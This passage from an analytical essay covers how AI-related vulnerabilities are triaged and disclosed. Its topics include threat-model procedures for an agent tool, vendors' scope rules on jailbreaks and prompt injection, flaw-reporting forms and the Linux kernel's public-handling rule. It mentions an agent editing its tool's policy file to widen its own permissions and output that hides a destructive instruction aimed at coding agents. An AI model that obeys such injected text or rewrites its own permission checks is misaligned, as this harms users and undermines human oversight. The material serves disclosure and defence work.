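These dispositions form a closed set, so a maintainer can't make up a new reason for rejecting an inconvenient report. The list of known false alarms is still empty, so step 1 matches nothing.

Because all the grounds for closing a report come before the question of whether Magpie broke a promise, a disclaimer overrides a promise when both seem to cover the same fault. One loosely worded disclaimer could therefore cancel a promise elsewhere in the document.

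### Three reports through the procedure

The first example comes from Magpie's maintainers. Magpie's GitLab adapter, which connects it to projects hosted on GitLab, follows a redirect to another host and sends the user's access token there. Magpie supports the adapter, and the attack needs no unusual configuration, so steps 1 to 3 don't match. The fault is in the adapter, not in a dependency. The attacker supplies a network response, whose content Magpie treats as untrusted. The threat model excludes attackers who can break the encryption that protects web traffic, but this attack doesn't require that. No disclaimer applies either.

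At step 8, the maintainer finds claim C-K3, under which certain adapters do not forward credentials when a server redirects them to a different site. The report is VALID, and its severity is critical because Magpie puts credential theft in the top tier.

Suppose someone reports that a skill told the model to summarise five issues and the model summarised four. The report matches nothing until step 7, where it falls under disclaimer D1, which covers a model's failure to follow its skill. Magpie doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, because a skill is only a prompt, and the model may misread it or follow other instructions instead. The maintainer closes the report as BY-DESIGN: property-disclaimed.

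Magpie instead makes promises about the checks around the model. For example, one tool inspects shell commands before they run, and Magpie claims that injected text cannot stop it from doing so. If a model ignored its instructions and got a forbidden command past that inspection, the report would be about the check. OpenClaw's rule on prompt injection draws much the same distinction.

The distinction is hard to apply where Magpie relies on the model to fulfill one of its claims. Under claim C-D3, an installation will stop if a release tag no longer points to the approved code. For Magpie's own releases, no program enforces this, and the model does the check by following the setup skill. If the model skipped the check and installed altered code, a report of the failure would contradict C-D3 at step 8. Read literally, however, the procedure could close the report at step 7, because Magpie disclaims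 any guarantee that the model follows a skill. The maintainers don't list this overlap among their open questions.

The last example is the leaked token again, but with the fault in the adapter for Forgejo, another code-hosting system. The attack works the same way and the user loses the same kind of credential, but Forgejo's adapter isn't among the eight that C-K3 names. No earlier step closes the report, and there is no broken promise to identify at step 8, so the answer is MODEL-GAP.

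A strict reading of position two would reject this report, since Magpie never promised that the Forgejo adapter was safe in this respect. Magpie's maintainers close a report if they have disclaimed the relevant protection, but escalate it if they only failed to mention it. This protects reporters from the gaps that any threat model will have.

### How an exploit changes the threat model

Every MODEL-GAP requires the maintainers to revise the threat model. In the Forgejo case, they would have to decide whether to extend C-K3 to that adapter or disclaim the protection. If they extended it, the report would come out as VALID when they ran it through the procedure again. They have already said they want the claim to cover every adapter eventually.

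A live exploit report would thus also have served as a threat-model submission. The reporter set out to show that a particular version leaks a token, and the maintainers also learned that they had never decided what to promise about a whole component. The new claim would apply to later versions and to different bugs with the same effect.

Magpie's maintainers have yet to make a similar decision. One of Magpie's tools asks other AI models to review proposed code changes, and some of those reviewers can read files outside the directory they receive. Magpie disclaims control over what a reviewer reads inside the directory but has no position on the files outside it. The maintainers must either confine the reviewers to the directory or disclaim the problem. Until they choose, they escalate any report about it.

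A public revision to the threat model, like a public fix, could reveal a vulnerability under embargo, so the maintainers would do better to work out the new claim in private and publish it with the fix.

### Testing the model on old bugs

A threat model can look sensible and still exclude bugs that its authors would want to fix. To check a draft for this problem, Magpie's maintainers ran about 40 past items through it blind, including issues, code changes and alerts from an automated scanner. They looked for anything the draft would have closed but the project had fixed.

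It would have. The draft went wrong in three places:

- It listed the tools for developing Magpie as unsupported. This would have closed a report about a test runner that followed file links out of its sandbox. Contributors run these tools on their own computers, so the maintainers brought them into scope.
- It disclaimed command-blocking rules in terms broad enough to include the rules that stop an agent from editing files. The agent platform enforces the file rules, and Magpie had fixed a case in which some of them had no effect.
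- It disclaimed the limits that a command tool called vetted-ops places on each caller, in words that also covered the tool's policy file. An agent had been able to edit that file and so change its own permissions.

The maintainers narrowed all three. A further review then found two more passages that could have been used to close reports about properties Magpie documents. A disclaimer about containers also covered the separation between different projects' containers, and the rule on dependencies could have been used to dismiss reports of hostile code in a dependency escaping Magpie's own containment. After these changes, none of the items the project had fixed led to a closure, and a repeat of the test in November 2026 gave the same result.

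The exercise also revealed subjects that the draft took no position on, so the maintainers added five claims. Two of these are that Magpie's tools send no usage data and that a malformed marker in a comment won't crash its reporting tools.

This is good evidence that drafting errors can hide real bugs, because the people who wrote the disclaimers did not notice the problem until they tried the disclaimers on cases. It is weaker evidence that the finished threat model is right, because the maintainers adjusted the text to fit these 40 items and then tested it on the same items. A fresh set might reveal more mistakes. The sample also contained few bad reports, so it can't show how well the procedure would cope with OpenClaw's stream of false alarms. None of the items was a published advisory, since Magpie has none.

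### Exclusion lists at curl and Groovy

Other projects began by listing the false alarms. curl, which has ended its bug bounty, publishes a list of problems it doesn't consider vulnerabilities, with 19 headings as of November 2026. For instance, a bug that lets a malicious server crash curl usually doesn't count. The maintainers reason that such a server could already cause trouble by stalling, and that applications have to cope with crashes anyway. They also exclude attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a strange curl command, because the attacker could have suggested a much worse command instead.

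Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who wrote *Scrutinize our assessments*, gives reporters a short version of position two: "If the problem is documented, then it likely isn't a vulnerability." The word "likely" is needed because several entries on curl's list have exceptions. A small memory leak doesn't count, but a leak that is large or exposes sensitive data might.

Some entries in the policy began as disputes over particular reports. In *This busy-loop is not a security issue*, Stenberg discusses a fault that made curl use a processor at full speed without doing useful work. He could see the reporter's point but decided the fault would hurt practically no existing user, and the reporter disagreed. The policy now excludes such loops, provided they eventually end, because applications must already handle transfers that keep the processor fully busy. Later reporters can read this reasoning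 before they start work on a proof of concept.

AI tools can also read a written threat model. One developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl's code and found that they had read the policy and applied it to their results. In one case, a scanner found a function that could call itself without limit and built a 150,000-line configuration file that triggered a crash. It classified the crash as an ordinary bug because the attack required someone to run curl with the attacker's configuration. The developer saw less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, though the comparison was informal and included no counts.

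This could save maintainers a lot of work, since the tool drops false alarms before anyone has to read them. It also makes mistakes in the policy harder to find. A reporter can object when a maintainer wrongly closes a report, but there may be no report to argue about if a scanner demotes its own finding. If someone had run a scanner on Magpie with the draft disclaimers in place, it might have set aside the bugs that the maintainers had fixed.

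Apache Groovy's *Threat Model* excludes several classes of report, but only by default. One class covers the many reports that Groovy can run commands or read files, which are normal functions of a programming language. The maintainers still assess each report for behaviour that would surprise a developer who had followed Groovy's security advice, and they tell people, "when in doubt, still report it".

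Apache Groovy publishes a structured version of its threat model for scanners, which pairs the main exclusions with exceptions. A scanner should normally discount an attack that relies on an application deliberately running untrusted code, but it should keep the finding if Groovy itself ran as code something the developer had supplied as data. It must pass ambiguous cases to a human as a MODEL-GAP and "never silently drop" them. When a scan produces many findings, Groovy's maintainers classify each one separately and keep only the VALID ones confidential.

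Groovy's history shows why a default exclusion needs exceptions. The maintainers advise developers never to load serialized objects (stored program data) from an untrusted source, and by default they reject reports that depend on doing so. Yet two such attacks received CVEs, one with a 2015 ID and one with a 2016 ID, because a Groovy component let a loaded object run code. The maintainers blocked that ability and left ordinary data loading alone. Under the present rules, they would normally classify a similar discovery as VALID-HARDENING and fix it in public without a CVE. Users would still get the fix, but those who rely on CVE alerts might not hear about it.

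Groovy also excludes text in a program's output that is aimed at AI coding agents. Its maintainers cite a 2026 release of a testing library that printed a destructive instruction, hidden from people watching the terminal but still present in the output an agent would read. They argue that Groovy should reproduce output faithfully and that the agent must treat it as data. OpenClaw wouldn't accept a report of an agent obeying that instruction unless the agent also crossed one of its boundaries. Each exclusion is reasonable for its own project, but a user who lost files this way could find that neither project considers what happened a vulnerability.

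## Position three: AI flaws beyond security need coordinated disclosure

Suppose a recruiter notices that an AI model ranks women below men with the same experience. The flaw involves no attacker, stolen data or crossed trust boundary, so a security team would probably close a report about it. The third position holds that the recruiter should still have a private channel for reporting it, and that the developer should have a process for judging the report and agreeing when to publish it. The same would apply to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and to unsafe behaviour that several companies' models share.

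### What makes something a flaw

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) named this position and set out its first detailed process in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. They judge whether unexpected behaviour is a flaw by the model's defined intent and scope. The intent is the developer's statement of what the model is for, who should use it and how well it should perform. The scope covers the inputs, outputs and uses that the developer considers valid, along with known limitations.

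Ordinary disclosure works poorly for models, partly because everyone expects a model to make mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails might only call for more training data. A report describing an easy way to get any message past the filter is much more valuable. But some outputs are so unacceptable to the developer that a report of a single instance is useful.

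Between these extremes, a reporter needs statistics. If a model gives a harmful answer in three out of ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. With 30 harmful answers in 100 attempts, the range narrows to about 21% to 40%. Even then, the figure applies only to the prompts the reporter chose, which may not resemble what users type.

Coordinated flaw disclosure makes four additions to the usual process:

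- The developer publishes an extended model card, a document that sets out the model's intent and scope in enough detail to judge a report against.
- The scope can grow to include common uses that the developer did not foresee.
- An independent panel settles disputes and unusual cases.
- An automated check helps to reproduce the reported behaviour.

The model card serves much the same purpose as the written threat model in position two, but the developer has less control over what is in scope. For instance, if many people started asking a general chatbot about their medication, medical advice could come into scope even though the developer had never listed it as a use.

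The panel is there because either side can mislead the other. Cattell and colleagues discuss Facebook's content moderation, which combines models, human reviewers and a complicated rulebook. Someone could make a working system look broken by collecting a few ordinary mistakes. Facebook could also reject a valid report by claiming its system was performing within normal limits, and outsiders wouldn't have the data to check.

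Even security failures can be hard to classify when the fault is in a model. After researchers found a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a notice, but the problem never received a CVE.

Organisers tested parts of this process at Generative Red Team 2, an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants received model cards and filed reports with statistical evidence, and an independent panel handled disputes. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, take the event as proof that structured outside testing can work at scale. A conference is a fairly easy setting, though, since everyone agrees to the rules in advance and the work ends after a few days.

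### Flaws that several companies share

By 2025 the discussion had moved from how one developer should judge a report to who else needs to see it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents proposals from 34 authors in machine learning, law, security and policy. The proposals mainly address "transferable" flaws. A jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on a competitor's, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the competitor's users exposed.

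The group proposes a standard report that lists the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the reporter should also say how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Developers would accept these reports through a dedicated programme that lets people file anonymously and still discuss the fix. Some developers offer only an email address, which makes it difficult to do both.

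A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could act on it, such as data suppliers, model developers, app makers and government agencies. It would decide how long to keep sensitive flaws secret before telling the public, and would consider requests to extend that period.

The proposals also include legal protection for researchers. A company's terms of service may ban reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers might need to test a system properly. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the published rules of engagement. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a matching "technical" protection against punitive account bans. Someone testing a hosted model has to use the developer's servers, so a ban can end the research without a lawsuit.

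### What the FLARE-AI form asks

FLARE-AI, released as a demo in mid-2026, is an open-source website that puts many of these proposals into practice. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and CISA. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so the site shows each reporter only the questions that apply to their case.

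Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition is broader than the one Cattell and colleagues gave in 2024, and it includes expected behaviour. Under the 2024 definition, a developer who has warned that a model invents facts might argue that an invented court case is expected and therefore not a flaw. That argument would not be enough to keep the invention out of FLARE-AI.

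The form opens with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when it is evidence, so a "yes" stops the submission and the site directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two ask whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. FLARE-AI has four types of report, which correspond naturally to the possible answers:

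| | Someone could misuse it | No obvious misuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| **No harm yet** | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The recruiter's discovery would be a real-world incident if the model had already kept someone from getting an interview, and a hazard if the recruiter had found the bias in a trial. A jailbreak that nobody had yet used to do harm would be a vulnerability, although it might not count as one under the CVE Program's rules.

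These questions don't separate threat submissions from live exploit reports. Submission A, the design concern, and submission B, the working web page, would both count as vulnerability reports, since neither had caused harm and an attacker could use either idea. Only the sender of submission B could fill in the steps to reproduce the fault. Because that field is optional, FLARE-AI suits submission A better than GitHub's private form does, but recipients have to read further to learn which kind of report they have received.

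A reporter must complete only six core fields, which cover the reporter (who can stay anonymous), the system, the type of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The longest version has about 30 fields. Optional ones include the reporter's plans for publication and a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. After the reporter chooses a product, the site displays the developer's policies that the flaw may violate. Separate questions cover harm to individuals and harm to society because some problems, such as a model flattering its users, may look minor in one conversation but serious across millions.

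The paper includes a sample report about an attack that copied part of several OpenAI models. The attacker combined two features of OpenAI's programming interface, one that revealed the probabilities of possible next words and one that let users adjust them. By comparing many answers, the attacker could work out the size of the models' internal layers and recover one whole layer of weights. Both features worked as intended, and the harm came from combining them. The sample report lists the severity as high, the reporter's plan to publish within 30 days, and two recipients, OpenAI and a general flaw database.

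### Sending one report to many recipients

In the last step, the site suggests recipients based on the earlier answers, and the reporter chooses among them. If the report names a model, the suggestions include its developer. Coordinators such as CERT/CC are suitable for security problems, and incident databases are suitable for harm that has already happened. The site produces the report in a machine-readable format, so each recipient can convert it for its own system.

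FLARE-AI keeps no copy of a report by default. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, which avoids creating a central store of unpatched flaws that attackers could steal. Longpre and colleagues also describe access controls that would give a developer the full technical details and an incident database only what is fit for the public. A live exploit report would need that separation because several of the databases exist to publish what they receive.

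Most of this routing is still a plan. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explained that, at launch, the demo delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of suitable recipients and a file to download.

One of FLARE-AI's working connections is to VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at CERT/CC and a related AI response team review each report from FLARE-AI. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and companies that build on the affected model. They can also assign a CVE and publish a notice.

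This gives reporters something close to the coordination centre the 2025 group wanted, but mainly for security problems. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability depends on a security policy, so the recruiter's bias report would probably not get a CVE or an embargo. An incident database could record it, but that would not require anyone to negotiate a fix.

The route to the US government has also changed since the launch. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* says that after 17 November 2026 anyone who wants CISA to act must use CISA's new platform, VINCE-NT. People can still send reports to CERT/CC through the older VINCE.

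### How other reporting systems compare

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases. Only three let reporters remain anonymous. Nine had a way to make reports public, and eight had a process for sharing them with other organisations. Their forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on MITRE's form for AI incidents.

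Long forms did not always collect what developers needed. To reproduce a fault in a model such as Claude, a developer may need to know the version and mode, and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms collected only the model's name or left the other details to a general text box. Recipients also said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, since that affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included this question.

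Many of the AI researchers the team consulted didn't know about these channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The channels also change. The comparison covered Anthropic's disclosure form as of July 2025, but by May 2026 Anthropic had closed that programme to new reports and redirected people to its bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

The comparison explains why someone might give up on reporting a flaw. There is less evidence that FLARE-AI solves the problem. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing parts, but the paper leaves its effects on reporting rates and triage speed to future research.

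### What AI vendors accept

A better reporting form is of limited use if the developer considers the reported problem out of scope. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of the 264 companies whose reporting channels the first section described. They took the companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and standard security contact files for disclosure policies. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

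The researchers divided the relevant parts of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement). The team then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each kind of problem.

| Kind of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
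| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were thus much more willing to receive reports about threats to their data and intellectual property than about their models' outputs. But these numbers are small and come from the minority of vendors that had addressed the subject.

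Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the 264 vendors as proactive because they explained how to report at least some AI problems. Another 115 had a reporting channel but did not mention AI problems. The remaining 103 were classed as restrictive, though only seven explicitly refused AI reports and the rest had no channel. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI problems may still fix them. The policy of the coding tool Cursor doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet the company has patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code.

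The team also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's racist answer than a security flaw that a vendor quietly fixed.

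The largest developers have been revising their rules, and they now tend to separate prompt injection from most jailbreaks:

- **OpenAI** used to treat the content of a model's answers as strictly out of scope. It has since opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme, for abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepts prompt injection when an attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent. Jailbreaks that only produce rude language or easily found information remain out of scope, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.
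- **Anthropic** excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations from its main bounty. As of June 2026, Anthropic gave an email address for them instead. It also runs a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably whatever the user asks, and Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers the public a form for those that reveal information about biological threats.
- **Google** divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three of them in its AI vulnerability programme as of January 2026. It sent the fourth, content violations, to other channels. Google's policy has given two reasons for rejecting jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing them completely may be infeasible.
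- **Microsoft** had a separate table for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities by August 2025. It had also changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor that Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust rewards and the criteria for them.

OpenAI's rule for agents is broader than OpenClaw's, under which a prompt injection counts only if it crosses a recognised boundary. None of these changes goes as far as the full third position. The developers have mostly added flaws that most resemble security problems, because an attacker can exploit them and a team can test a defence.

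### Vague scope, more reports and no patch

A vendor could reasonably complain that "undesirable effects" covers almost anything a user dislikes. Piao and colleagues note, by comparison, that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what to call a flaw involves value judgements, and that others may dispute theirs.

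The best reply is that a developer can receive a report without agreeing with it. If developers accept a wide range of reports, people don't have to guess the right category before they write, and the recipient can sort the reports afterwards. OpenAI does something like this when it considers unlisted flaws case by case, provided there is a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. But that test would exclude many reports of bias, which may have no specific fix. Someone has to settle disputes over such reports, and FLARE-AI only passes reports on, with nothing like the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed.

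More channels also mean more work for maintainers. OpenClaw was already receiving about twelve private reports a day under much narrower rules. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a researcher a day or more. A single form that removes that effort also lets a careless reporter send a report to a dozen organisations in a few minutes, and each one has to assess it. Some security researchers the designers consulted worried about floods of reports that differed only in the wording of a prompt.

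They suggested software that would group reports by meaning. Standard fields should help too, because a recipient can sort reports by model, severity and type before reading them. Piao and colleagues propose that vendors need not pay for each report of harmful content but should at least track the trends. This would suit problems such as misinformation, where a thousand similar complaints may be more informative than any one of them.

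The lack of a patch is a harder problem, because an embargo is meant to give the vendor time to prepare one. To fix a flaw, a developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose, and may not know whether any of these will work. If nobody can fix the flaw, a long embargo only keeps users from finding out about it.

Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for widely recognised problems that attackers could soon exploit and that have a specific, feasible fix. The term includes the most severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both agree to a longer wait and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

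Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to deliver it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If it found that a chatbot encouraged users' delusions, for example, there would be a good case for publishing at once, because attackers would gain little from the news and families could choose a safer product.

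Even if a flaw hasn't been fixed, Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help someone make a dangerous weapon, especially if the flaw is in a model that people have already downloaded and no one can recall. It may also withhold some of its test prompts so it can check whether a developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the model to refuse the published examples.

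This convincingly answers the objection about patches, but it weakens the comparison with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. For many behavioural flaws there may be no private period to coordinate, and the evaluator alone decides whether the developer gets any notice. That leaves the position with a shared reporting form, wider distribution of reports and protection for the people who report.

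### Protection for good-faith research

People who reported AI flaws had little protection when researchers first studied the issue. Stanford HAI describes a study of seven leading generative AI developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. Piao and colleagues later found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI promised legal protection, compared with only 18% of those that didn't.

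HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for other companies, now offers standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. It promises not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The terms apply only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

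HackerOne's terms build on the US Justice Department's decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. The terms also cover research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, finds no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten bills it examines. One Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". A cautious developer might respond by blocking a researcher who was using its model for authorised security testing.

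A dispute in October 2026 exposed several gaps in such terms. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) says the agents got into internal business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' software. Drawing on The Washington Post, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* that the agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

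Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the models' weights or the code for its AI systems, and had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

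This was an ordinary security breach, not a flaw in a model, but researchers who study flaws need answers to the same questions, including whose systems the permission covers. Anthropic can authorise tests of its own accounts and software, but it may have no right to authorise an attack on a supplier's product, even though a real attacker would use that route. HackerOne's terms would not cover systems outside the adopter's control either. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Good-faith terms could require researchers to stop at the supplier's boundary and report the suspected path, or the company could get the supplier's consent beforehand.

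The terms also need to specify when researchers must stop after a successful break-in. Opening one salary record may be enough to prove access, and reading more does further harm while proving little else. The phrase "absolute minimum" is too vague to settle a later dispute. A clearer rule might require researchers to stop at the first sensitive record, notify the company immediately and hand over a complete log. This is even more important with AI agents, which can open many files before the person running them notices.

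Finally, someone has to decide whether the researcher followed the rules. As of June 2026, Anthropic's bounty gave the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Longpre and Appel's proposal would limit that discretion by requiring evidence of a broken rule, but the company would still be judging a critic of its own security. An independent panel like the one in coordinated flaw disclosure could compare the researcher's logs with the company's. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, so both sides would have had records to compare.

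## Position four: bugs found with AI should be handled in public

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the vulnerability. According to the fourth position, maintainers can't assume this about a bug found with AI, because anyone else can run the same tool on the same code. They should therefore discuss the bug in public and fix it as fast as they can.

The Linux kernel's developers have made this view a written rule. The kernel isn't an AI system, but its maintainers face much the same flood of AI-assisted reports as OpenClaw's do.

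### How the kernel got its rule

The argument began on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source software. On 28 April, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, asked whether embargoes still had any point for bugs that researchers find with large language models (LLMs). Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack and other projects, was getting more reports than the developers could comfortably handle. Stanley also worried about leaks through AI services, whose operators reuse customers' prompts as training data. A maintainer who asks a chatbot to help fix a secret bug might therefore help a later user find it.

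Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the same thread that maintainers should assume such bugs are already public, since they can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, was already working that way. He removes unneeded details from the note that accompanies a fix, merges the fix and issues a release (Tarreau, 2026). He thinks embargoes now harm security, because each day of waiting leaves users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. A determined attacker wouldn't need the best model, and could find the problem more slowly by running a small one several times.

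Other maintainers had seen the collisions themselves. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same issue while it was still under embargo. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) said that duplicate reports of kernel bugs were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

On 6 May, Tarreau was revising the Linux kernel's security documentation when Linus Torvalds, its creator, proposed going further and declaring any security bug found by AI to be public. Tarreau replied in the same exchange, titled *Documentation*, that this reasoning was "only 99.9% true". He had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days, but he had also used AI tools to find bugs that nobody else had found. He knew that the results depended heavily on the user's skill and, even more, on luck. He wanted an exception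 for reporters who were fairly confident that nobody could repeat their work, though he admitted that most reporters wrongly believe this of themselves.

The developers adopted the rule that month. Torvalds pointed to it on 17 May when he released a test version of the kernel, in a post that GamingOnLinux (2026) quoted. He wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", and complained that people on the private security list spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

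### What secrecy costs

The argument for the rule is that several people find the same bug at about the same time. They report it to a private list, where they can't see each other's messages, so maintainers have to sort out the duplicates by hand. Meanwhile the bug stays unfixed, which helps any attacker who has also found it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, vulnerability reports to the Linux kernel's list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in two years. Most were valid, so better filtering would not have solved the problem, because recognising a valid duplicate also takes time. On a public tracker, a reporter can search for the bug before reporting it.

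Stanley added that overworked coordinators were accidentally breaking embargoes before distributors had received enough warning, and that developers were using public AI services to write fixes for bugs that were supposed to be secret. Many resisted being told to stop. Stanley also argued that public reports would let a much larger group help with the fix. The kernel's developers similarly say that the quality of a fix can suffer when a few people work on it in private, because they may overlook a legitimate use of the code or lack the machines to test on.

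Whether handling a bug in public helps users depends on how much time it saves and how likely it is that an attacker already knows about the bug. Suppose a private fix takes 40 days and a public one takes 10. The public fix exposes users to every attacker for 10 days. The private fix exposes them for 40 days if an attacker already knows, and not at all before release if none does. Working in public therefore reduces expected exposure only if the chance that an attacker already knows is more than one in four. The true threshold is probably higher, because one attacker with a secret can do less damage than everyone who reads a public tracker.

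### One report in two parts

As of September 2026, *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug that "you must treat it as public". The reason given is that several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters are still told not to share a reproducer publicly. They should mention that one exists, and maintainers can ask for it in private.

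Position one asks the reporter to choose a channel for the whole report. The kernel's rule divides the report instead.

| Part of a live exploit report | Position one | Kernel rule for AI-found bugs |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong, and in which version | Private | Public |
| Reproducer | Private | Private, if a maintainer asks |
| Proposed fix | Private until release | Public |

For submission B, the web page that extracted a stored key, the sender would post the version number and explain that the approval check ignores images. The sender would share the page and the logs only if a maintainer asked for them.

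The documentation is less clear about serious bugs. The private list is for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users, and anyone unsure whether a bug qualifies should report it privately, because the developers would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability. But the AI rule has no exception for serious bugs. Someone who uses AI and finds what may be an easy way to take over a server could reasonably follow either instruction.

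The instructions for AI assistants add to the confusion. One passage is written as if the report will go to a public list. Another has the assistant prepare the patch for the maintainers and the list, but the report and the reproducer for the maintainers only. A reporter whose assistant followed the second passage would end up with a private report.

The rule also covers more than Torvalds's argument, which was about "more or less standard AI tools". It applies to any AI assistance in identifying the bug. An expert who spent a month guiding a model through obscure code must treat the result as public, just like someone who typed a single prompt. Tarreau's proposed exception isn't in the text. Since maintainers usually rely on the reporter to tell them how a bug was found, the expert could avoid the rule by not mentioning the model.

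The kernel loses less secrecy under this rule than most projects would, because its maintainers already release fixes for undisclosed bugs as soon as they can. They hold a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while OpenStack allows embargoes of up to 90 days. A project that adopted the rule but fixed bugs more slowly than the kernel would expose its users for much longer.

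### How often people find the same bug

Researchers were independently finding the same vulnerabilities long before AI. *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, a vulnerability has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered during a 90-day embargo, so secrecy is well worth keeping. Even then, rediscovery was more common in popular products. The blog post *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* describes a Windows vulnerability from 2009 that at least six researchers found independently.

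The closest figure to a current rate comes from Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing project Samba, who wrote in May that "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs are reported more than once. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but it is far above the old estimate. It also means that about two-thirds of the bugs have only one known finder, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats every AI-assisted find as public.

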